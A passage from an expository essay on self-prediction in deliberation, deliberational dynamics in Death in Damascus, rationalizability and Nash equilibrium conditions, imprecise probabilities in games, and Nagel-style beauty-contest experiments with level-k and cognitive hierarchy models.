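James Joyce, another critic, agrees with Spohn that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his view that we need credences about our own decisions to explain what causes our actions, although they don't justify them. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. As red comes to look better, the diner becomes more confident that she will decide on red, and once she is certain, she has decided. Believing something because you like it is ordinarily wishful thinking, but because her belief makes itself true, her evidence for it grows as it gets stronger.

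Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. In Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, having a credence means being disposed to choose some gambles over others. A gamble on your present choice only adds a reward to one of the options, so the theory has no place for a credence about that choice. But it is easy to extend. If the diner's phone estimates from her past orders how likely she is to choose red, and the phone's estimates count as hers, then she has a credence about her choice. Joyce extends the theory differently, by counting an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief, which Ramsey would not do.

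Both sides can agree that someone who is deciding may set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, explain this with the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather instead of examining your own mind. Similarly, suppose a guest house owner asks whether you will have toast, and also whether you expect to order it today. While you are deciding, you can answer the second question only by deciding whether to have toast.

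On this account, a gap in the diner's credences is not unusual. Suppose a detective was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to say that her credence is still 0.75, but she doesn't have a new one yet.

Levi thinks his thesis disqualifies Newcomb's problem as a proper decision problem, so the dispute is not only about words. Suppose you think the predictor has a 90% chance of being right whichever choice you make, and also a 90% chance of being right whichever prediction it has made. Let *x* be your credence that you will take one box and *y* your credence that the predictor expects you to. Then *x* = 0.1 + 0.8*y* and *y* = 0.1 + 0.8*x*. Both must therefore be 0.5, so your beliefs about the predictor commit you to a credence about your own choice.

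Rabinowicz, who sets out these equations, points out that some decision theories need only the probability of each prediction given your choice, not the probability of your choice given the prediction, so your credence about your choice can stay undefined. Causal decision theory may need more, because it values an option by what it would bring about, and your choice can't change what the predictor has already done. You therefore need a credence about what the predictor did, and that credence may depend on what you expect to choose.

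### How the credences move

Brian Skyrms's 1990 model, which Hájek summarises, assumes that people do have credences about the choices they are making. A person starts with a credence for each option and works out what each is worth. She then raises her credence in any option worth more than the average value of the options, weighted by her current credences, and repeats the process. The diner prefers white whatever her credence, so her credence in white keeps rising towards 1.

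Frank Arntzenius built a decision theory on this idea in 2008. In his version, deliberation ends when a person's credences stop changing, which can happen while she is still far from certain what she will do. Joyce holds that deliberation normally ends when the person is certain of her decision.

Certainty about what you will do may be unstable if the value of an option depends on how likely you think you are to take it. The standard example is Death in Damascus. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come for her tomorrow. She can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death never predicts wrongly, and he has already chosen the city where he expects her to be. She survives only if she and Death are in different cities.

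Let *p* be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, and count her life as worth 1. Because Death predicts perfectly, *p* is also her credence that he is waiting in Aleppo. Nothing she does now can change where he is, so by causal decision theory going to Aleppo is worth 1 − *p* and staying is worth *p*. If *p* is 0.2, going is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 0.2, so she becomes more inclined to go and *p* rises. Once *p* passes 0.5, staying is worth more. The two options are worth the same only when *p* is 0.5, so her credence settles there.

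Suppose that going to Aleppo also brings a bonus worth 0.2 of a life, whether or not she survives. Going is then worth 1.2 − *p*, which equals the value of staying when *p* is 0.6. The bonus makes her more confident that she will go, and therefore more confident that Death is in Aleppo. At 0.6, this added danger cancels the bonus.

Finally, the payoffs can be reversed, so that a perfect predictor leaves a prize worth 1 in the city where it expects the agent to be. If *p* is her credence that she will go to Aleppo, going is worth *p* and staying is worth 1 − *p*. The more confident she is that she will choose a city, the more likely she thinks the prize is there, which gives her more reason to choose it. Her credence has equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 1, but the one at 0.5 is unstable because any small change from it grows.

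The table follows a simple rule like those of Skyrms. In each round, the traveller adds to her credence in each option the amount by which its value exceeds that of the status quo, then rescales her credences so that they sum to 1. For example, at *p* = 0.2 in the original case, the status quo is worth 0.32 and going is worth 0.48 more, so her new credence in going is (0.2 + 0.48)/1.48, or about 0.459.

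| Round | Credence in Aleppo, original case | With the 0.2 bonus | With the payoffs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.512 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.551 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.570 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.496 | 0.581 | 0.272 |
| Approaches | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the payoffs are reversed and she starts at 0.6 instead of 0.4, her credence approaches 1. As on the bank-run curve, the outer resting points attract nearby beliefs and the middle one repels them, so the city she ends up in depends on which side of the middle point she starts on, and it can be the worse one. If Aleppo carries the bonus here too, the middle point moves to 0.4. Starting at 0.3, she becomes certain that she will stay in Damascus and gets a prize worth 1, although she would have got 1.2 if she had become certain of going to Aleppo and gone there.

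In the original case, the evidence leaves her with a credence of 0.5 and no reason to prefer either city. If she decides on Aleppo anyway, her belief that she will go there makes itself true, as Joyce says, but it also convinces her that Death is there and that she should have stayed.

The result depends on the traveller revising her credences gradually. If she jumped straight to certainty that she would choose whichever city looked better, she would switch between them forever. The result also depends on how she values her options. Evidential decision theory values an option by how good you would expect things to be if you learned that you had taken it. Since Death predicts perfectly, each city is then worth 0 whatever her credence is, and a bonus for Aleppo makes it the better choice. This fits her certainty that she will die wherever she goes, which is hard to reconcile with valuing each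 option at half a life. Rabinowicz nevertheless thinks that credences about present choices help to explain why people waver in cases like this.

### Past behaviour and a live choice

The traveller could base her starting credence on how she has behaved before. Hájek counts a person's past choices as evidence about her present one, along with the choices of similar people and any slight inclination that only she can feel.

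Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* uses an example from Berislav Marušić to show that such evidence has a different role for the person choosing. Someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her exercise resolutions. In another version, she always keeps them but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova argues that the runner should treat them differently, because she controls whether she trains but not the lottery. If she regards her training as a matter of luck, she may cause the failure she predicts.

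Suppose the runner is deciding whether to run this morning, and she will run if she decides to. Her record is evidence about whether she will run only because it is evidence about what she will decide. Once she has decided, her decision is better evidence than the record.

But training for a marathon takes months, and today's decision does not settle whether she will keep training. Joyce lets people set aside evidence only about the choice they are making now. Ramsey thought that a person could treat a future choice as a question of fact, such as "Shall I be able to keep it up?" The 30% record is good evidence about whether she will, and she can use it to plan, for example by joining a running club. Vavova makes a similar point about smokers: those who ignore how hard it is to quit, and try without support, are more likely to fail.

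Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, mentions the familiar character Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. Suppose he is deciding whether to accept the commission. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. He should accept only if his credence that he will write it is above 0.6. This credence is about a later choice, so even Levi would allow it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a complete ban on using such predictions, but argues that what he would do if he were fully rational and strong-willed should still carry some weight.

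Hieronymi is more interested in what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Someone who always repays her debts can be nearly certain that she will repay this one without her prediction conflicting with her decision. The debt is a good reason both to pay and to expect that she will. If she is completely certain, Levi would say that keeping the money is not an option for her, while Hájek would say that it is, because she is able to keep it.

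Habits can also be very predictable, but the evidence for them mostly comes from occasions when the person didn't deliberate. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for 20 years will almost certainly drink it tomorrow. But if she considers giving it up, those mornings are weaker evidence of what she will do, because she wasn't considering it then.

### Predictions made by someone else

Amanda Askell argues in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that free choice can limit other people's predictions too. She imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, and a rebel called Bob. When Bob sees the predicted probability that he will do something, he does it if the probability is below 50% and doesn't do it otherwise. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but no prediction he sees can be accurate.

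Askell concludes that if people are free to choose, we cannot always predict what they will do, even with full information about them and even if they never choose at random. This conclusion is weaker than Levi's thesis because it allows people to have accurate credences about many of their own choices, but stronger because it applies to outside observers. If Bob predicts his own choice, he may be unable to rebel against the prediction, because he might always know what he is going to do by the time he acts.

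Bob's response function is the same as the health agency's. The agency follows a fixed rule, so the difficulty does not depend on free will. The researchers could still put an accurate prediction about Bob in a sealed envelope.

People with strong habits or reliable characters often don't react to predictions like this. If the coffee drinker hears that she has a 95% chance of having coffee tomorrow and behaves as usual, her response function is flat and the prediction is accurate. If a friend tells the woman who always repays her debts that she will repay this one, she can agree and still freely decide to repay it. Askell grants that accurate prediction may often be impossible when the prediction affects the choice, and suggests that this might not be very concerning.

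## What common knowledge of rationality rules out

The rebel Bob sees the prediction about him before he acts. Two people who choose at the same moment see no such prediction, so each has to predict the other by working out what a sensible person would do, and each knows that the other is doing the same.

Suppose that both players are rational, in the sense that each chooses a best response to some belief about the other, and that this is common knowledge. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked which strategies these assumptions rule out, and called the remaining ones rationalizable. A rationalizable strategy is a best response to some belief about the rival's move. Every move that this belief allows the rival must in turn be a best response to some belief about the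 player's own move, and so on without end.

A simple procedure finds these strategies by first deleting, for each player, every action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. It then deletes every action that is not a best response to any belief in which the others play only the remaining actions, and repeats this step until it can delete no more.

In one of Bernheim's examples, Ann picks a row and Ben picks a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's.

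| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| a3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| a4 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Ben never has a reason to pick b4. Tossing a coin between b1 and b3 would give him a higher expected payoff than b4 in every row, so whatever he believes, at least one of those two columns has a higher expected payoff than b4. Once b4 is ruled out, a4 gives Ann nothing, while a2 gives her at least 3, so a4 is ruled out too.

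The deletions then stop, although the game's only Nash equilibrium is a2 and b2. Ann can defend a1 by expecting b3. Ben would pick b3 if he expected a3, Ann would pick a3 if she expected b1, and Ben would pick b1 if he expected a1, which brings the chain back to a1. Bernheim points out that if Ann plays only a1 and a3, Ben plays only b1 and b3, and they outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, compared with 3 in the equilibrium.

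### Two producers and three

Two producers of mineral water each decide how much to bottle without seeing the other's choice. Bottling costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If the total exceeds 1, the price is negative and they pay to have the water taken away. A producer who bottles *x* while the other bottles *y* earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*), which is highest at *x* = (1 − *y*)/2. If she is unsure about *y*, she can use its expected value in the formula.

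| Round | Outputs that survive | What the producers must know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | nothing about each other |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | the other is rational |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | the other knows this too |
| 4 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | one more layer |
| 10 | 0.3330 to 0.3340 | seven layers more than in round 3 |

Nobody bottles more than 0.5, because that is the best output even if the other producer bottles nothing. A producer who knows this expects at most 0.5 from her rival, so she bottles at least 0.25. A rival who knows that will bottle at most 0.375. The best response changes by half as much as the expectation, so each round halves the range, just as retraining halves the distance to the stable model when *ρ* is 0.5. Only 1/3 survives every round, so the producers can predict each other exactly without any record of past behaviour.

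With three producers, the best output is (1 − *Y*)/2, where *Y* is the total a producer expects the other two to bottle. The first round again leaves outputs from 0 to 0.5. But *Y* can now be anything from 0 to 1, and the best responses to those totals run from 0.5 down to 0, so the second and later rounds remove nothing.

For example, a producer can justify an output of 0.1 by expecting each rival to bottle 0.4. Each rival would bottle 0.4 if they expected 0.1 from each of the others, and so on. The same argument justifies any output *x* up to 0.5, with each rival expected to bottle 0.5 − *x*. If all three started at 0.1 and kept responding to one another's last output, they would alternate between 0.4 and 0.1 forever.

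The three-producer game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each bottles 0.25. With *n* producers the equilibrium price is 1/(*n* + 1), so it falls toward zero, the cost of production, as producers join the market. *On the Dominance Solvability of Cournot Games* (1995) contrasts this with Bernheim's result that, in markets of this kind with enough firms, every output from zero up to the monopoly output survives deletion, so adding firms makes the outcome less determinate.

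Better data on demand or costs would not narrow the range for three producers, because they already know both. A record of how much the other two usually bottle could narrow one producer's belief, but that record adds information about those two people beyond what rationality implies.

### Coordination games and what an equilibrium needs

In the bank game with two depositors, the procedure deletes nothing, because each action is the best response to expecting the same action from the other depositor. All four combinations of choices survive, including those in which only one depositor withdraws. In those cases, each depositor wrongly expects the other to make the same choice, but neither has reasoned badly. For games in which people want to match each other, common knowledge of rationality therefore gives a set of possible outcomes, which may include every outcome of the game.

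A Nash equilibrium requires players' beliefs about each other to be correct as well as defensible. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that common knowledge isn't necessary for this. If every player is rational and knows what the others will do, their choices form an equilibrium by definition. In one of the paper's examples, Rowena and Colin each know that the other will choose the less rewarding of two meeting points, and each goes there, although Rowena thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Colin is unsure where she will go.

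Players usually don't know each other's choices and have only conjectures, which are probabilities for what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture.

Suppose that depositor A thinks B will withdraw with probability 0.5, and that B knows this. Withdrawing is A's best response to any probability above 0.2, so B must be certain that A will withdraw. If A knows that B is certain of this, A must be certain that B will withdraw too, which contradicts the 0.5. Only three pairs of conjectures pass this test:

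- Both are certain that the other will wait.
- Both are certain that the other will withdraw.
- Each gives the other a probability of exactly 0.2 of withdrawing, so that neither prefers one action to the other.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger, partly because two players may hold different conjectures about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger add the requirements that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

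Even when the conditions hold, there may be several equilibria, as the three pairs of conjectures show. The theorem assumes that players already know each other's expectations and doesn't explain how they came to have them. A precedent or convention may determine which equilibrium they reach, and in some games small doubts about what others know may do so too. Bernheim recalls Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without arranging a place. Two natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to go.

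### Should a player just put a probability on the rival's move?

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that a player does not need equilibrium to decide what to do. They treated the rival's move as an uncertain event like any other. A Bayesian, who represents all her uncertainty with probabilities, should give each possible move a probability based on whatever she knows about the rival, then choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

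Suppose one of two water producers has watched her rival bottle 0.5 in ten similar markets and expects the same again. On Kadane and Larkey's view, she should bottle 0.25, not the equilibrium output of 1/3. If the rival does bottle 0.5, she earns 0.0625, compared with 0.0556 from bottling 1/3. If the rival bottles 1/3, she earns 0.104, compared with 0.111.

John Harsanyi replied that this discards the most important information in a game, that the rival is also rational and is trying to predict her. Rationality should limit what she believes as well as how she responds to it. A rational rival would bottle 0.5 only if he expected her to bottle nothing, and the second round of deletion rules that out. If the two producers' rationality is common knowledge, she cannot expect him to bottle 0.5.

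Whether rationality is common knowledge is a factual question, and ten markets at 0.5 are good evidence that it isn't. Where it is, Harsanyi is right about two producers, because only one belief is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. With three producers or in the bank game, many beliefs are, so a player who has to act needs some other basis for choosing among them. Kadane and Larkey's advice applies in those cases even if everyone is rational, although it doesn't supply the probabilities.

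Harsanyi thought a fuller account of rationality would supply them. In 1988 he and Reinhard Selten published a theory intended to select exactly one equilibrium in every game. The theory uses a "tracing procedure", which starts from a rough belief about each player and gradually replaces it with what that player would actually do.

In the bank game, the rough belief comes from supposing that the probability the other depositor assigns to a withdrawal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. He waits only if that probability is below 0.2, so the rough belief is that he withdraws with probability 0.8. Withdrawing is the best response to this belief, so both depositors plan to withdraw. As these plans replace the rough belief, the probability of withdrawal rises from 0.8 to 1. Withdrawing remains the best response throughout, so the procedure ends in a run.

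But Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to another principle, which favours an equilibrium that is better for every player. Both depositors do better if both wait than if both withdraw, so the theory selects waiting. Harsanyi dropped this priority in a revised theory in 1995, under which both depositors would withdraw. Each principle looks reasonable, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't decide between them. Bernheim had already argued that a technique for isolating a single equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, not a consequence of rationality. It would predict behaviour only if people already saw its answer as the obvious one.

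### Sets of outcomes for an observer

Instead of choosing one belief, someone can represent uncertainty about a game with a set of probability distributions. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, does this from the viewpoint of an observer who knows what the players have revealed about their payoffs and nothing else. In his main example, two players want to match, but they disagree about where. Say that Ann and Ben are each choosing between a jazz concert and a folk concert:

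| | Ben: jazz | Ben: folk |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: jazz | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: folk | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Ann chooses jazz, she must prefer its payoffs to those of folk, given what she expects Ben to do. She should therefore accept a small bet that pays the difference between the jazz and folk payoffs if she chooses jazz. Nau counts an outcome as irrational if an observer could combine such bets so that he never loses money, and wins some from the players when that outcome occurs.

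Nau and Kevin McCardle proved in 1990 that an outcome passes exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a plan for both players at random and privately tells each their own part. The odds of drawing each plan form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the mediator whenever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's part carries no information about the other's.

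If the mediator tells Ann to choose jazz, she will obey only if she thinks Ben is at least half as likely to be at jazz as at folk. So the probability that both choose jazz must be at least half the probability that Ann chooses jazz and Ben folk. For Ben to obey when told to choose folk, the probability that both choose folk must also be at least half that probability. Together, these conditions mean that the probability that each goes alone to their own favourite concert is at most 1/2. Similar conditions mean that the probability that each goes alone to the other's favourite is at most 1/5. The probability that both go to jazz can still be anything from 0 to 1.

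More evidence would shrink this set. If Ann and Ben are each willing to bet with certainty that the other will match their choice, the observer can rule out that they go separately. Only mixtures of "both jazz" and "both folk" remain, and if he learns that they tossed a fair coin, he can give each outcome a probability of 1/2. Nau presents this as an answer to some of Kadane and Larkey's questions. Common knowledge of the rules limits what the players can believe, but usually leaves room for them to disagree.

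The set can also be wide because the observer doesn't know how the players value money. In matching pennies, one player wins a dollar from the other if their coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. If neither player minds risk, the only correlated equilibrium gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. With the risk-averse players in Nau's example, the bets they accept are compatible with any probability from 1/15 to 8/15 for each outcome. These numbers combine how likely an outcome is with how much an extra dollar would be worth if it happened. If the players' attitudes to risk were common knowledge, the set would shrink to 1/4 for each outcome.

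### Players who guard against the worst probability

A player can also use a set of probabilities to choose her own action. Liu (2013), in *Rationalizability under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers players who choose the action whose lowest expected payoff across the set is highest. Peter Klibanoff and Larry Epstein had studied the same idea in the 1990s.

Liu's example can describe a food seller and a festival organiser. The seller can stay at home and earn 4, or go to the north or south field, where she earns 10 if the organiser holds the festival there and nothing otherwise. If she goes to either field, the organiser gets 1 from holding the festival in the north field and 2 from holding it in the south. If she stays at home, the organiser gets 10 from the north and 1 from the south.

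Suppose the seller assigns a single probability *r* to the south field. She expects 10*r* from going south and 10(1 − *r*) from going north. One of these is at least 5, so she never stays at home. Knowing this, the organiser chooses the south field and the seller goes there too, which is the only rationalizable outcome.

Now suppose the seller's probabilities for the south field range from 0.2 to 0.6. In the worst case she expects 2 from going south, 4 from going north and 4 from staying at home, so staying at home is one of her best choices. The organiser can justify choosing the north field if she thinks the seller may stay at home. In the end, common knowledge of rationality rules out no action for either of them.

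The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the seller cannot choose her field by tossing a coin, because that would give her an expected 5 wherever the festival was, which is better than staying at home. The second is that she judges actions by their worst case. Liu also considers players who accept any action that is best for at least one probability in their set, and they have the same rationalizable actions as players with single probabilities.

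Here the set represents a player's uncertainty about her rival's choice, so evidence can shrink it. Liu suggests thinking of the rival as drawn at random from a large population. Each probability in the set is then a possible frequency of choices in that population. If records of many similar organisers raised the lower limit for the south field from 0.2 to 0.45, the seller would expect at least 4.5 from going south and would no longer stay at home.

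### Choices that are best against every belief

Rationalizability can permit foolish confidence. Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. A player who names 1 can never lose. But she can justify naming 7 if she is certain that the other player will name 8. He would name 8 if he were certain that she would name 9, and so on without end.

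A cautious player would allow some chance of every move, but that can conflict with reasoning about a rational rival. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2019), in *Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity*, explain the conflict with this game, in which Ann picks a row and Bob a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

Bob gets the same payoff from either column if Ann chooses top, but does better with left if she chooses bottom. He will therefore choose left if he gives bottom any probability at all. Ann cannot both be cautious, which requires giving right some probability, and know that Bob is rational and cautious, which requires giving it none.

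Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin let Ann hold a set of beliefs and count her choice as rational only if it is best against every one of them. Her set might include the belief that Bob will certainly choose left and the belief that he will do so with probability 0.9. Top is best against both, so she can reason about Bob and still be cautious. But some sets leave her no rational choice. If her set included both certainty that Bob will choose left and a belief that gives left a probability of only 0.4, top would be best against the first and bottom against the second, so no choice would be rational.

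Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin prove that, if the range of beliefs that players might hold is rich enough, their assumptions lead to the familiar procedure of repeatedly deleting every strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. If this takes several rounds, a player's set of beliefs must include, for each round, one that gives some probability to every strategy still left.

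In Liu's example, the seller's range might come from a lack of data. Ann's two beliefs instead represent two requirements on her reasoning, so she needs both even if she has watched Bob choose left a thousand times. Those observations could raise her cautious belief from 0.9 to 0.999, but she could not raise it to 1 and still be cautious.

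## Guessing what others will guess

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and tries to predict what the others will choose. If she thinks they are sensible too, she tries to predict what they will predict. Keynes called this the third degree and believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. He used the competition to describe professional investors, whose guesses about one another help set share prices.

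No one can win this competition by reasoning alone. If everyone expects everyone else to pick the same six faces, those six win, whichever they are. As in the bank game, common knowledge of rationality does not rule out any outcome.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied a variant that has only one equilibrium. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.67, and a guess above 66.67 never does better than 66.67 itself. If all the players know this, nobody guesses above 66.67 and the target is at most 44.44. If they all know that too, the limit falls to 29.63, and another layer of shared knowledge lowers it to 19.75. After *n* layers the limit is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the twelfth layer and approaches 0 as *n* grows, so 0 is the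 only guess that is never ruled out.

With two players, nobody needs these layers of reasoning, because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 80, the target is 33.3 and 20 is closer. A player who guesses 0 therefore cannot lose, whatever she believes about her rival. With three players, she can lose if the other two guess 30 and 40, because the target is then 15.6, which is closer to 30 than to 0.

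### What people guess

Alain Ledoux, the editor of the French puzzle magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*, ran the game years before Nagel did. *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* (2009), a blog post by the economist Alvin Roth, reproduces an account of the contest. In 1981 almost 15,000 readers entered a puzzle competition, and 4,078 of them tied. Ledoux sent them new puzzles as a tiebreaker. In the last one, they had to choose a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000,000, as close as possible to two-thirds of the average. The average was 134,822,738.26, or about 13.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, which made the target about 9. These readers had all solved a series of hard puzzles, and each knew that the others had too. According to *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (Bühren, Frank and Nagel, 2012), Ledoux was the game's forgotten inventor and was identified after he entered a later contest for chess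 players.

Nagel's players were a less select group. Groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds in a classroom, and after each round she wrote every guess, the average and the target on the blackboard. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. Four groups, 67 people in all, played the two-thirds game.

Their first guesses averaged 36.7, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody guessed 0, and only 6% guessed a number below 10. Almost half of the guesses fell between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, and few fell between 25 and 30. The two common ranges contain 33.3, which is two-thirds of 50, and 22.2, which is two-thirds of 33.3. People seem to have started from 50, the average of random guesses, and multiplied by two-thirds once or twice. If they had been eliminating numbers from 100 down, their guesses would have bunched near 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6.

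Nagel also ran groups in which the target was four-thirds of the average. Players cannot eliminate any number in that game, yet the median first guess was 66, close to four-thirds of 50.

In the two-thirds game, guesses fell in every group from round to round:

| Group | Round 1 average | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.7 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| B | 37.7 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
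| C | 32.9 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| D | 36.4 | 26.5 | 16.7 | 8.7 |

If each round's starting point is the previous average instead of 50, the most common guess was about two steps below it in rounds 2, 3 and 4. The guesses fell because the starting point did, not because the players were reasoning more deeply. Nagel explains the changes by a simple kind of learning. Players who had gone too little below the starting point tended to go further next time, and those who had gone too far tended to go less far. This pattern fits 73% of the changes in the groups whose target was below the average.

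The target varied across larger contests. Bühren and Frank (2009), in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, report a target of 21.5 among more than 6,000 chess players. Earlier targets were 24.1 in an internet experiment, 14.7 in a German science magazine and 12.6 in the *Financial Times*. They suggest that newspaper and magazine readers have more time and think one step further. Chess skill hardly mattered, and the 28 grandmasters averaged 33.0, slightly above the 32.2 of the whole sample. The grandmasters' guesses were not much closer to the target than other people's, which suggests that they had not worked out that the answer is 0 and then allowed for weaker players.

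### Models of limited depth

Level-k models describe players who stop reasoning after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player chooses at random, so her guess averages 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on, so a level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

In a cognitive hierarchy model, a player who reasons to level 4 believes that the others are spread over levels 0 to 3, which is more plausible than believing that they are all at level 3. She knows the true relative proportions of those levels, but overlooks anyone who reasons at least as deeply as she does. The model usually assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution, so a fraction e^(−τ)τʰ/*h*! of people are at level *h*, where *τ* is the average level.

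With *τ* = 1, there are as many players at level 0 as at level 1, so a level-2 player expects an average of (50 + 33.3)/2 = 41.7 and guesses 27.8. The table compares the two kinds of model.

| Level | Level-k guess | Hierarchy guess, *τ* = 1 | Hierarchy guess, *τ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 25.4 | 20.9 |

In a population with *τ* = 1, guesses average 37.8 and the target is 25.2, both close to Nagel's figures. Deep thinkers do well in this model because their guesses approach 25.2 instead of 0. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models by multiplying the share of each lower level by a number between 0 and 1, once for each step between that level and the player's own. The formula gives the hierarchy guesses when this number is 1 and the level-k guesses when it is near 0.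 When it is 0.5 and *τ* = 1, a level-2 player guesses 25.9.

Players can reach the same guess by different reasoning. Someone who names 22 could be at level 2 of a level-k model or at level 3 of a hierarchy with *τ* = 2. Some experimenters therefore put players in teams and read the messages that teammates send each other. In the coding scheme of *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a player who expects others to choose 50 to 55 and proposes 35 is at level 1. A player at level 2 also recognises that others will adjust their guesses, and may ask how many will.

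Logic alone can't answer that last question. A perfectly rational player in one of Nagel's groups should have guessed about 25, and a guess of 0 would have lost. She could have found the right number only from evidence about how such people guess. Based on the results above, 24 is a sensible guess among students and 13 among newspaper readers.

Such evidence also loses its value when everyone has it. Suppose an experimenter announces that the average will be 36.7. If all the players believe her and respond as well as they can, they name 24.5, which becomes the actual average. The best response to any announced average is two-thirds of it, so the only fixed point is 0. If half of a large group has read Nagel's results and names 24.5, while the other half still averages 36.7, the target drops to 20.4. A player with good data on how deeply people reason therefore also has to estimate how many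 of the others have the same data.

### Wanting to be right and close to the average

People often care about the truth as well as about one another's guesses. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled this mixture. Suppose that many beekeepers are each setting a price for this year's honey. Each wants her price to be close to what the honey is really worth, *v*, and also close to the average price that the others charge. The coordination weight *r*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the second aim. Her best price is then

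*a* = (1 − *r*) × (her estimate of *v*) + *r* × (her estimate of the average price).

Everyone sees a trade newspaper's estimate *y* of the honey's value, and each beekeeper also has a private estimate *x*. Both estimates contain random errors. Morris and Shin measure an estimate's reliability by its precision, 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public estimate has precision *α*, and each private estimate has precision *β*.

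1. Weighting each source by its precision, a beekeeper's best estimate of *v* is (*αy* + *βx*)/(*α* + *β*).
2. Suppose that all the others put a weight *κ* on their private estimates and 1 − *κ* on the newspaper's. Their private errors cancel out across a large population, so the average price is *κv* + (1 − *κ*)*y*.
3. Substituting this into the formula for the best price gives (1 − *r* + *rκ*) × (her estimate of *v*) + *r*(1 − *κ*)*y*.
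4. Her private estimate *x* enters only through her estimate of *v*, so its weight is (1 − *r* + *rκ*)*β*/(*α* + *β*). She is in the same position as everyone else, so in equilibrium this weight equals *κ*.

Solving for *κ* gives *β*(1 − *r*)/(*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)). The weight on the public estimate is therefore

*α*/(*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

If the two precisions are equal and *r* is 0, the weight is 1/2, which reflects only how reliable the two sources are. If *r* is 0.5, the weight is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. In that case, if the newspaper's figure is 60 and a beekeeper's own estimate is 48, she thinks the honey is worth 54 but charges 56.

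The extra weight comes from her beliefs about other people's beliefs. She expects the others' private estimates to average 54, and they have all seen the 60, so she expects their estimates of *v* to average 57. The newspaper's figure has a weight of 1/2 in her own estimate of *v*, 3/4 in her estimate of the others' average estimate, and 7/8 at the next order of belief, and it keeps rising with each further order. Her price combines all these orders, each counting half as much as the one before.

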